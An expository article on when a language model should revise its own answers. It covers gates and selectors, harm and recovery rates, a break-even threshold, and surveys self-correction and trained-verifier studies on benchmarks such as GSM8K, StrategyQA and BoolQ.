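# Training a small model to decide when a language model should revise its answer

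## The two decisions in revising an answer, and when revision helps

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, having learned from an enormous body of writing which piece is likely to come next. Its first answer to a question may be wrong, so people often ask it to edit that answer or start again. Researchers call this refinement, resampling or re-generation. "Revision" is more neutral. In *SCREWS*, Shridhar, Jhamtani and colleagues (2023) avoided "refinement" because it implies that the second answer is better, when it is sometimes worse.

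Revision involves two decisions. The first is whether an answer needs revision, and the second is whether to return the original or the revision. The model that wrote the answers, called the generator, can make both decisions if its prompt (the text that instructs it) calls for them. A separate model, often much smaller, can also learn to make them.

### One problem from start to finish

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, includes roughly this sample problem: Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person get? The four batches make 96 cookies, so the answer is 6.

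Suppose the generator takes a batch to be one dozen, counts 48 cookies and answers 3. A gate, a judge given only the problem and this first answer, estimates whether the answer is wrong. If the gate flags it, the generator receives the problem again, usually with its earlier answer, and writes a revision that counts 96 cookies and answers 6 each. A selector, a judge given both answers, compares them and returns one as the final answer. If the gate had not flagged the 3, the generator would not have revised it and 3 would have been the final answer.

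Revision can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose the generator correctly answers 6, the gate flags it by mistake, and the revision changes it to 3. A selector can still choose the original answer, which is why *SCREWS* put a selection stage after its sampling and "conditional resampling" stages. *SCREWS* mostly relied on prompted language models for its judgements. In the same year, *The ART of LLM Refinement* (Shridhar, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) trained separate models, an Asker as the gate and a Truster as the selector.

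A gate acts before the second answer exists, so whenever it keeps the first answer, the system doesn't have to generate a second one. A selector needs both answers, and Zhang (2026) points out in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* that such a rule cannot provide the same savings.

### Terms and benchmarks

A reasoning chain is the written working that leads from a question to an answer. In the cookie problem, the chain includes the line that calculates 96 and the line that divides by 16. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical step in a chain as a logical deduction or an intermediate conclusion. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task, which adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for that task.

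A verifier is a model or program that assesses an answer, its working, or both. Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers that take a problem and a candidate solution and output the probability that the solution is correct. They labeled the training solutions by final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as correct.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers that researchers use to compare models. Three benchmarks matter most for the early work on trained judges and the calculations below.

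The cookie problem comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems written by people, each taking two to eight steps to solve. About 1,300 of them form the test set. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, although one of the three samples they print seems to have one. In that problem, six people at a party drink 22 of 36 sodas, which leaves 14, but the printed solution adds a stray 3 to the sodas drunk and arrives at 11. A generator that answers 14 would be marked wrong, and a revision from 14 to 11 would count as an improvement. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists further invalid questions and counts GSM8K among the saturated benchmarks, on which leading models have little room to improve.

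StrategyQA consists of 2,780 yes/no questions that do not spell out the steps needed to answer them. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) use one as the title of their paper, *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* To answer it, one has to think of comparing Aristotle's lifetime with when the laptop was invented. People answered 87% of the questions correctly, and the best system of the time answered about 66%.

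*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) pairs each of about 16,000 yes/no questions with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. The questions are real Google searches, such as whether a hurricane has ever hit the UK. "Yes" is correct about 62% of the time, so a model that always answers "yes" gets that score. Human annotators score 90%.

### Four outcomes and two rates

When a model revises its first answer once, a right answer can stay right or become wrong, and a wrong answer can become right or stay wrong. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) based its measures of self-correction on these four cases. It reported that prompts that made a model better at keeping right answers tended to make it worse at fixing wrong ones, and vice versa.

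Two rates summarise the four counts. The harm rate, *h*, is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong. The recovery rate, *r*, is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right. On a yes/no question, any change to a wrong answer corrects it, so *r* is the share of wrong answers that the generator changes. On GSM8K, revision can replace one wrong number with another.

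Let *a* be the generator's initial accuracy, and suppose that it revises every answer and always keeps the revision. Out of *N* questions, *N*(1 − *a*) first answers are wrong, and revision repairs a share *r* of them. The other *Na* are right, and revision spoils a share *h* of those. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by *N* gives

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

This is arithmetic, so it holds exactly for any set of questions on which someone has counted the four outcomes. Revising every answer raises accuracy only if *r* exceeds *h* multiplied by *a*/(1 − *a*). Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, notes how steeply that multiplier rises with initial accuracy. It is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. A generator that is right 95% of the time therefore loses accuracy if its harm rate exceeds one in nineteen, about 5.3%, even if revision repairs every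 mistake.

Results on a materials-science benchmark fit this pattern. Across five models, *MatSciBench* (2025) counted 342 answers that self-correction made worse and 233 that it made better. The loss was 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. The formula predicts this ordering even if *h* and *r* are the same at every level of difficulty, because more of the first answers to easy questions are right and can be made wrong.

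Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to determine the two rates. Reitich reworks a published result in which GPT-4's score on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. Revision may have repaired none of the nine wrong answers and spoiled 8 right ones, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17, so the recovery rate could be anything from zero to 100%.

### Two worked cases

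Zhang's September 2026 study of 29 models gives the counts. In each run, the generator received its earlier answer and an instruction to check it, but no new evidence. Meta released both models below in July 2024, and the numbers in their names give their size in billions of parameters. Newer models have long since surpassed them.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
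| Right stays right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right becomes wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong becomes right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong stays wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Initial accuracy *a* | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Harm rate *h* | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Recovery rate *r* | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Change from revising everything | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The recovery rate is the same in both columns, and the larger model has a much lower harm rate. Revision still raises the smaller model's accuracy and lowers the larger model's, because they started with different proportions of right and wrong answers. The smaller model had 1,089 wrong answers to repair and only 230 right ones to spoil, so it needed a recovery rate of just 4% to break even. The larger model had 349 wrong answers and 2,921 right ones, so it needed 46%.

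Neither case is clear-cut. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, gives the 8B model 84.5% on GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning. A starting accuracy of 17.4% therefore suggests that the prompt, the output limit or the scoring lowered the first answers' score. Zhang's scoring counts a missing or unreadable final answer as wrong, so a revision that only restates the same result in a readable form can count as a recovery.

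That effect can be large. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated the effect of changed answers from the effect of formatting, which determines whether the scoring program can extract an answer. Formatting had the larger effect in the 12 combinations of model and task where many answers were unreadable. In a smaller test on two much larger models, revision appeared to raise scores by as much as 27.5 points, but none of the gain came from changed answers.

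Zhang rechecked individual records for two GSM8K runs, but not for this one, so the number of formatting repairs among the 381 recoveries is unknown. The 25.5-point gain is a poor indication of how revision would affect a well-prompted model. If the 8B model started from Meta's 84.5% and kept the same two rates, revising every answer would lower its accuracy by 10.7 points. The rates would surely change with the prompt, but whether revision helps or hurts clearly doesn't depend on the model alone.

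The BoolQ result is in doubt because of the labels. When Clark and colleagues carefully relabelled 110 questions, the new labels differed from the originals 10% of the time. The model disagrees with the answer key at a similar rate, on 10.7% of questions, so some of its 349 "wrong" answers are probably defensible. The loss is also small, with Zhang's 95% interval running from −2.1 to −0.1 points.

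### What a gate changes

A gate sends only some of the answers to revision. Let *t* be the share of wrong answers that it catches and *f* the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. Only the wrong answers it catches can recover, and only the right answers it flags can suffer harm, so each term of the formula shrinks by its own factor:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*tr* − *afh*.

Chen and colleagues use the same identity in different notation. Setting *t* and *f* both to 1 gives the formula for revising every answer. A gate that flags answers at random has *t* equal to *f*, so it only shrinks the gain or loss. A gate can turn a loss into a gain only if *t*/*f* exceeds *ah*/((1 − *a*)*r*), which is 159/122, or about 1.3, in the BoolQ case.

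A gate doesn't need to be very accurate to meet that standard. On the BoolQ counts, a hypothetical gate that catches 60% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones would send about 209 wrong answers and 292 right ones to revision, 15% of the total. At the measured rates, revision would repair 73 of the wrong answers and spoil 16 of the right ones. The net gain is 57 answers out of 3,270, or about 1.8 points, whereas revising every answer lost 1.1 points. The gate helps even though more than half of its flags are false alarms, because revision leaves most right answers unchanged.

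The best possible gate is an oracle, a hypothetical judge with access to the right answers. It would flag every wrong answer and no right ones, so revision would raise accuracy by (1 − *a*)*r*, or 3.7 points in the BoolQ case. A perfect selector working on a full set of revisions would reach the same accuracy by keeping all 122 recoveries and rejecting all 159 spoiled answers, but the generator would first have to write 3,270 revisions.

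On GSM8K, the same hypothetical gate would gain only 17.0 points, compared with 25.5 from revising everything, because it blocks 40% of the recoveries to avoid a small number of losses. With *f* held at 10%, a gate would have to catch about 90% of wrong answers just to match unconditional revision. Zhang therefore insists on comparing a gate with both never revising and always revising. If a gate were compared only with the first answers, its measured gain would include improvements that revision produces without it.

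### The break-even rule

Most trained gates produce a probability, and someone has to choose the level at which it triggers a revision. Let *p* be the probability that a given first answer is wrong. Revising it repairs an error with probability *pr* and creates one with probability (1 − *p*)*h*. Revision is worthwhile when *pr* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, which rearranges to

*p* > *h*/(*h* + *r*).

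The threshold is 35% for the GSM8K case and 13.5% for the BoolQ case. With no information about individual answers, the best estimate of *p* is the overall error rate. This is 82.6% for the GSM8K case, far above the threshold, and 10.7% for the BoolQ case, slightly below it. These results match the table, which shows a gain for GSM8K and a loss for BoolQ.

The rule also explains both results of the hypothetical gate. On BoolQ, about 42% of the answers the gate flags are wrong, compared with about 5% of those it passes, so the 13.5% threshold falls between the two groups. On GSM8K, even the answers it passes are wrong 68% of the time, which is above the 35% threshold, so they should all have been revised.

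Medicine has a rule of the same form. According to *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, treating and not treating are equally good when the probability of disease is 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing *B* with *r* and *H* with *h* gives the break-even rule.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, derived the rule for questions about company accounts and built a gate on it. They scored the separate facts that a complete answer must contain, so their *p* is the share of those facts that a draft gets wrong or leaves out. The break-even value of *p* varied widely with the method of revision. A general instruction to check and revise recovered 8.1% of the missing facts and damaged 6.7% of the correct ones, which puts break-even at about 45%. A method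 that compares individual claims with the source and edits only the mismatches recovered 13.8% and damaged 2.4%, which lowers break-even to about 15% and makes it sensible to revise even answers that are probably right.

The rule gives equal weight to spoiling a right answer and repairing a wrong one, and it does not count the extra generation against revising. If spoiling a right answer matters twice as much as repairing a wrong one, *h* counts double and the BoolQ threshold rises from 13.5% to about 24%.

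The stronger assumption is that *h* and *r* are the same for every answer. Guo and colleagues say that their rates are averages and that the rule guarantees nothing about an individual question. Reitich tested average rates on generated arithmetic problems of varying depth. Pooled rates could mispredict accuracy when the mixture of problems changed, and using separate rates for each depth reduced the average error. Using separate rates requires knowing which group a problem belongs to, and on GSM8K, features visible in the problem statement explained only a little of the variation in either rate.

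A gate makes this harder, because the answers it flags are not a random sample. Zhang separates identifying a wrong answer from predicting a useful revision, because a low-confidence answer may stay wrong after a second attempt. The right answers that a gate flags are plausibly also low-confidence ones, which are the most likely to change when the model is asked to reconsider. Both effects would reduce the 1.8-point gain in the BoolQ example. Either alone would eliminate the gain only if recovery among the flagged answers fell from 35% to below 8%, or if harm rose from 5.4% to above 25%. Smaller changes in both could nearly eliminate it. If recovery halved and harm doubled, the gain would shrink to about 0.15 points.

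## How a model judges and selects among its own answers

The baseline that a trained judge has to beat is the generator acting as its own gate and selector.

### Self-ask and self-select

In *SCREWS*, the model that generates an answer also decides whether to revise it, a step called self-ask. Shridhar and colleagues showed the model four example checks, two of correct solutions and two of incorrect ones, and then a problem with its own solution. The model had to begin its reply with "Yes" if the solution was correct and "No" if it wasn't. After a "No", it went straight on to write a new solution, so one call produced both the decision and the revision. In self-select, the same model reads two solutions to a problem and picks one.

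Most of these tests used the July 2023 version of ChatGPT, a model long since surpassed, as the generator. Reasoning step by step, it solved 71.6% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt. Self-ask flagged only 5–15% of problems for revision. Since 28.4% of the first answers were wrong, it must have missed about half of the errors or more, even if every answer it flagged was wrong. Keeping every revision raised accuracy to 73.0%.

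Changing the method of reasoning helped a little more. When the revision broke the problem into sub-questions, accuracy reached 73.7%. When both the first answer and the revision used sub-questions, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 71.3%.

In a harder test, Self-select chose between two answers that the model had written independently, one with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and one with sub-questions. Alone, the two methods were right 71.6% and 71.9% of the time. Self-select reached 74.9%, and an oracle that always picked the better answer would have reached 85.4%.

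Those four figures also imply how often self-select chose correctly when only one answer was right. At least one answer was right on 85.4% of problems, so both must have been right on about 58%, leaving about 27% on which exactly one was right. To reach 74.9% overall, self-select must have picked the right answer in about 62% of those cases, compared with 50% for random choice.

Selecting between two answers improved GPT-4's score, and most of the gain remained when ChatGPT, a weaker model, made the choice. GPT-4 scored 91.5% with step-by-step reasoning and 90.8% with sub-questions from the dataset. Its score rose to 93.1% when it chose between its own answers and to 92.6% when ChatGPT chose.

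On StrategyQA the model often lacked the facts, and checking its own answer could not provide them. Revision lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 74.5%, and self-select raised it only to 75.8%. When Shridhar and colleagues put the relevant facts into the revision prompt, accuracy rose to 79.0%. Self-select then lowered it slightly to 78.4% because it rejected some good revisions.

They also tried to separate the check from the rewriting, using a prompt that only estimated the probability that an answer was correct. This failed because the estimates were poorly calibrated. If a judge is well calibrated, then, for example, about 70% of the answers it rates as 70% likely to be correct are correct. The break-even rule compares this probability with a threshold, so it is of little use when the probabilities are unreliable. Shridhar and colleagues suggested fine-tuning models for both decisions but did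 not test any in *SCREWS*.

### Self-correction with and without the answer key

Several early papers had reported much larger gains from self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some of those gains depended on an oracle. Those experiments compared each answer with the answer key and stopped revising as soon as it was right, so revision could never make a right answer wrong.

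Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without an oracle. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again based on its review. It could repeat the last two steps once. Without the oracle, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. CommonSenseQA, the second benchmark in the table, consists of everyday questions with five possible answers.

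| | First answer | One round, no oracle | Two rounds, no oracle | With oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 on GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 on GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 on CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Reitich later reworked the result showing GPT-4's first-round loss on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 answered every question in each set, whereas GPT-4 answered 200 from each.

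The gains in the last column are weak evidence that the models can correct themselves, particularly on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a program were told when an answer was wrong and guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried. With two extra attempts at a five-way choice, it would correct half of the errors. It would reach 87.9% starting from GPT-3.5's first answers, close to the 89.7% in the table, and 91% starting from GPT-4's, which is higher than GPT-4 itself reached.

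GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the GSM8K problems after two rounds of self-correction without an oracle. On the rest, it changed a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

They also traced some apparent gains to weak first prompts. They reran an earlier experiment on CommonGen-Hard, which tests whether a model can write text that includes a given list of concepts, and revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. But the feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When the first prompt gave fuller instructions, the first answers scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

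### Whether the prompt and the temperature explain the losses

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argued that the experiment was at fault. Its review prompt told the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. The experiment also ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At zero, the model always writes the piece of text to which it assigns the highest probability, while at higher settings it sometimes writes another, so a "correct" or "incorrect" verdict can flip by chance.

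They therefore set the temperature to zero and tried a neutral prompt, which asked the model to verify whether its response was the most appropriate answer. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% initially, 66.3% after the fault-finding prompt, and 76.0% after the neutral one. The neutral prompt raised the average score across six benchmarks by 0.6 to 1.1 points for each of the four main models they tested.

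The wording clearly matters, but the improvement looks less impressive in counts than in these percentages. With the fault-finding prompt, GPT-3.5 changed 149 of its 927 right answers on CommonSenseQA to wrong ones and corrected 32 of its 294 wrong answers. With the neutral prompt, it changed 11 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12 wrong answers, a net gain of one.

The neutral prompt avoided harm mainly by making revision rare. GPT-3.5 changed only 40 of 1,221 answers and left 90% of its wrong answers unchanged. On GSM8K it changed 12 of 1,319 answers and corrected four of 295 errors. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the fault-finding prompt did slightly better, correcting 17 wrong answers and making nine correct ones wrong.

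On CommonSenseQA, the fault-finding prompt led the model to change 138 more right answers than the neutral prompt did, or 15% of those it had kept under the neutral prompt. It also led the model to change 46 more wrong answers, or 17%. The extra changes therefore had almost nothing to do with whether the answer was right. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation for the losses, but it also means that the neutral prompt mostly removed random changes and did not reveal an ability to judge answers well.

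Temperature had a smaller effect. With the neutral prompt, raising it from 0 to 1 turned GPT-3.5's gain of 0.1 points on CommonSenseQA into a loss of 1.9 points. With the fault-finding prompt, the loss grew from 7.6 points to 8.8. In a test on 200 questions, revision at temperature 0 raised GPT-4's score from 81.0% to 84.5%. This only matched the bottom of the range for its first answers at temperatures between 0.3 and 1.2, which scored 84.5% to 86.5%.

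Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature zero with three review prompts. Accuracy fell in every case. The mildest prompt asked the model to verify its answer and explain. After one round with this prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell by half a point on GSM8K and 2.5 points on CommonSenseQA.

More recent models show the same pattern. Zhang gave 11 models five different revision instructions for the same first answers on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Stronger instructions to switch answers added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

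A cautious procedure can also prevent nearly all revision. In one of Zhang's runs, OLMo-3-7B answered 533 of 1,319 GSM8K problems correctly and then had to reply KEEP or CHANGE for each answer. It replied KEEP 869 times, and the program kept another 432 answers by default. Accuracy did not change, leaving 786 answers wrong. Prompt wording explains much of the size of the early losses, and temperature explains a little, but correcting for both in these experiments mostly produced procedures that keep nearly every answer.

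### Finding mistakes and fixing them

A model can fail to correct itself because it doesn't notice the mistake or because it can't repair it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested the two abilities separately.

They first built a dataset called BIG-Bench Mistake, which contains 2,186 reasoning chains by PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model of the time, with a label for the first logical error in each chain. The chains come from five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic, and closing every open bracket in a sequence (the "Dyck languages" task). For the first four tasks, at least three people marked each chain, and they agreed almost perfectly despite having no special expertise. A program did most of the labelling for the bracket task. About 85% of the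 chains in each of the first four tasks end in a wrong answer, a far higher share than a good generator would produce.

A model got credit only if it named the exact step of the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 52.9% overall, when it gave a yes/no verdict on each step. GPT-4-Turbo reached 48.3% with the same method. PaLM 2 Unicorn, which was checking its own reasoning chains, never exceeded 24.7%.

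The prompting method had a large but inconsistent effect on how well models found mistakes. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, it found 90.7% of the mistake locations in the object-tracking task but only 10.3% in logical deduction. Across the models with results for all three methods, more elaborate checking also led to more errors being reported in chains that had none. Tyen and colleagues suspect this is because each extra check gives the model another chance to report an error.

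A gate only has to decide whether the final answer is wrong, not locate the error. Tyen and colleagues tested models on this by counting any reported mistake as a prediction that the answer was wrong. Their score combines missed errors and false alarms. A program that called every answer wrong would score 78, because most of the answers are wrong. GPT-4's step-by-step verdicts beat that score on four of the five tasks, but never by more than eight points. Tyen and colleagues judged the approach a poor way to decide whether an answer is correct.

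To test repair on its own, they told PaLM 2 Unicorn where its first mistake was. Their procedure, which they call backtracking, kept every step before the mistake and regenerated the faulty step at temperature 1, trying up to eight times to get a different step. The model then completed the rest of the chain at temperature 0. If the original chain contained no mistake, they kept the original answer.

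When the model was given the true location of the faulty step, the recovery rate ranged from 18% in arithmetic and bracket completion to 44% in object tracking. The harm rate ranged from zero to 11%, because some chains reach a right answer despite a faulty step, and regenerating that step can change the answer. Backtracking from a randomly chosen location still recovered between 5% and 22% of wrong answers. Part of the gain therefore came from trying again, but knowing the location increased the recovery rate by a factor of 1.7 to 3.5.

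"Can correct them" is generous, since more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong even on the best task. The gain also depends on initial accuracy, as the formula in the previous section implies. Using the object-tracking rates, Tyen and colleagues calculated that a model with 50% initial accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one with 99% would fall to 92.8%. Revision neither helps nor hurts at an initial accuracy of about 87%. These figures are imprecise because the harm rate is based on only three of 45 correct answers becoming wrong.

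Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested the same kind of hint without the answer key. Three older models first located the errors in their own wrong answers to harder GSM8K problems, then tried to correct the answers using those locations. The hint lowered GPT-3.5's recovery from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. Li reports that hints hurt all three models, but the paper's table shows DeepSeek's recoveries rising from five to eight out of 30, a sample too small to settle much. The other two models did worse with their own error locations than with none, whereas true locations helped PaLM 2.

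In the same experiment, models varied widely in how often they recognised that their answers were wrong. GPT-3.5 caught 82% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku caught 10%. But Li measured this only on wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would score 100%. We therefore can't tell from these figures which of the two models would make the better gate.

### A small classifier trained on other tasks

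If finding mistakes is the bottleneck, a separate model could find them. Tyen and colleagues listed several reasons to train a small classifier instead of fine-tuning the generator. The classifier takes less computing power and data to train. It works with any generator, including one available only through a company's interface, and developers can update it without changing the generator. It also points to a particular step, which helps people see what went wrong.

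They fine-tuned PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model than Unicorn, on the labelled mistakes. For each of the five tasks, they trained a classifier on the other four and tested it on the one left out. They compared these classifiers with Unicorn, which judged each chain as a whole after seeing three examples. The last column below gives Unicorn's best score from any of the three prompting methods.

| Task | Small trained classifier | Unicorn, whole chain at once | Unicorn, best prompting method |
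|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22.3% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 37.7% | 18.0% | 55.7% |
| Logical deduction | 6.0% | 6.7% | 38.0% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 26.0% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| Bracket completion | 33.6% | 11.0% | 17.9% |

In Tyen and colleagues' comparison, the classifier won on four of five tasks, an encouraging result for a small model on unfamiliar tasks. Against the best prompt for each task, however, it won on only three and lost badly on the other two. Those prompts need a separate call for every step, so the classifier would still take much less compute. GPT-4's yes/no verdicts on each step beat the classifier on all five tasks.

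None of these scores was high enough for backtracking. Tyen and colleagues simulated classifiers that gave the true location a fixed percentage of the time and a wrong one otherwise. For most tasks, the recovery rate exceeded the harm rate once accuracy reached about 60–70%, while the trained classifier's best score was 37.7%.

Even 60–70% would not be enough for a good generator. When clearly more than half of its first answers are right, a recovery rate just above the harm rate lowers accuracy. The experiment showed that some skill at finding mistakes transfers between tasks, but it did not produce a usable judge. Tyen and colleagues thought more training data might produce one.

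### Self-judgement in 2026

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers divide into parts that a model can check one by one. They identified the feedback, rather than the rewriting, as the bottleneck.

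Results with newer models are much better than those reported in 2023, though they depend heavily on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models at temperature zero on seven sets of problems and games. Revision improved the average result in 31 of the 35 combinations of model and task, and 19 of those improvements were statistically significant.

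The largest gains were on SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%. The other benchmarks in the table below are BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which require expert knowledge. The harm and recovery rates were calculated from the outcome counts that Stav and colleagues published.

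| | Claude Haiku 4.5: first accuracy | Harm | Recovery | Gemini Pro: first accuracy | Harm | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 97.0% | 0% | 100% |
| BBEH, open answers | 28.8% | 24% | 14% | 80.9% | 0.5% | 9% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 84.0% | 3% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 77% | 12% | 34.2% | 27% | 16% |

"Gemini Pro" means Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first three rows and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last.

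On SAT, both models behaved almost like a generator with an ideal gate. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 spoiled 77% of its right answers and repaired 12% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5% because it had many more wrong answers to repair than right ones to spoil. A rise in accuracy on a hard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

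Gemini 3 Pro's results on BBEH are more impressive because it rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one, despite starting above 80%. It gained only about one point on each half of the benchmark. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning towards the first answer, leaving less for a second pass to correct.

Two other language models rated each BBEH task for how easy its answers are to check. Tasks with higher ratings tended to show larger gains, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Where there was no clear standard of correctness, a model could revise far too often. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

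Zhang's September study is less favourable, though it mostly covers smaller models with freely available weights. Asking for a revision of every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 runs on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. Self-correction may work poorly on BoolQ because first answers are often already right and there is little working to check in a yes/no answer.

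Another approach is to show the generator past mistakes to help it judge new answers. Li, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, collected a generator's mistakes and had a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, explain and correct them. When the generator checks a new answer, it sees the most similar stored cases. If it accepts the answer but its output shows high uncertainty, the system flags the answer anyway. The generator then writes a new answer using the stored cases as a guide, without seeing its earlier attempt.

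Across nine benchmarks, GPT-3.5 scored 61.2% with a single answer. Three rounds of ordinary self-critique reduced that to 50.4%, and the new method raised it to 69.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 64.2%, 52.6% and 68.1%. Replacing the generator's verdicts with an oracle's added about seven more points for GPT-3.5 and eight for Llama, so Llama still lost more points to imperfect judgement than it gained from the method.

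On a harder version of GSM8K, GPT-3.5 with this method corrected 38.6% of its wrong answers and made 4.5% of its right ones wrong. When an oracle decided which answers to revise, it corrected 46.6% of the wrong ones. If the errors GPT-3.5 caught were no easier to correct than the ones it missed, its own check caught about five in six. That is far better than the 2023 self-ask results, which came from a model in the same family.

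It is less clear how much of the overall gain comes from judging answers. Li and colleagues also tried showing the stored cases to the generator before its first answer, without checking or revising that answer. GPT-3.5 reached 66.0% this way, about four points less than with the full method. Llama-3.1-8B reached 68.2%, compared with 68.1% with the full method.

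## Training a small model to detect answers that need revision

A generator that judges its own answers badly can still supply training data for a better judge. Benchmarks such as GSM8K include training questions with their right answers, so a program can mark thousands of the generator's attempts. To train the gates described below, researchers sample several answers to each training question, label each one right or wrong by its final result, and train a model to predict the label from the question and the answer.

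### From ranking answers to flagging them

Cobbe and colleagues applied this method to GSM8K in 2021, using versions of GPT-3 as both generator and verifier. They trained the generator for two passes over the roughly 7,500 training problems, then sampled 100 solutions to each problem, which gave about 750,000 labelled examples. Further training would have improved the generator's best guess, but its samples would have become too similar, and the verifier would have had fewer kinds of mistakes to learn from.

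Cobbe and colleagues' verifier is a language model with a small added component that outputs a probability. They kept training it to predict text while it learned to judge solutions, which improved its judgements. They also had it output a probability after every token, or piece of text. A version that judged only complete solutions improved faster at first but soon began to overfit, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. They suspect that judging throughout a solution makes a verifier less likely to simply memorise right answers.

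Cobbe and colleagues used the verifier to rank 100 solutions to each test problem, not to request revisions. With this ranking, a generator with 6 billion parameters slightly outscored a fine-tuned one with 175 billion that answered once. Another experiment, more relevant to gates, varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and the verifier remained useful when it was much smaller than the generator. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the verifier often relies on "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell a generator's good solutions from its bad ones. If so, a small gate doesn't need to be able to solve the problems itself, but it may learn little beyond the patterns in one generator's solutions.

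Labels based only on the final answer don't account for faulty reasoning. This hardly matters for a gate meant to raise a benchmark score, because the benchmark also scores only the final answer. It matters much more if the judge must also identify which step went wrong.

### How the Asker learns

In *The ART of LLM Refinement*, Shridhar and colleagues used the recipe to train the Asker, a model that decides whether an answer needs revision. They started with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023. The main model generating the answers was the 70-billion-parameter version.

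They first fine-tuned the small models on GSM8K's 7,473 worked solutions, to train them to solve such problems before training them as gates. They then sampled five answers to each training question from the 70B generator, at temperatures from 0 to 0.8 to get some variety. They labeled each answer "Yes" if it was wrong and needed refinement, and "No" if it was right. This produced 35,000 training examples for GSM8K and 9,000 for StrategyQA.

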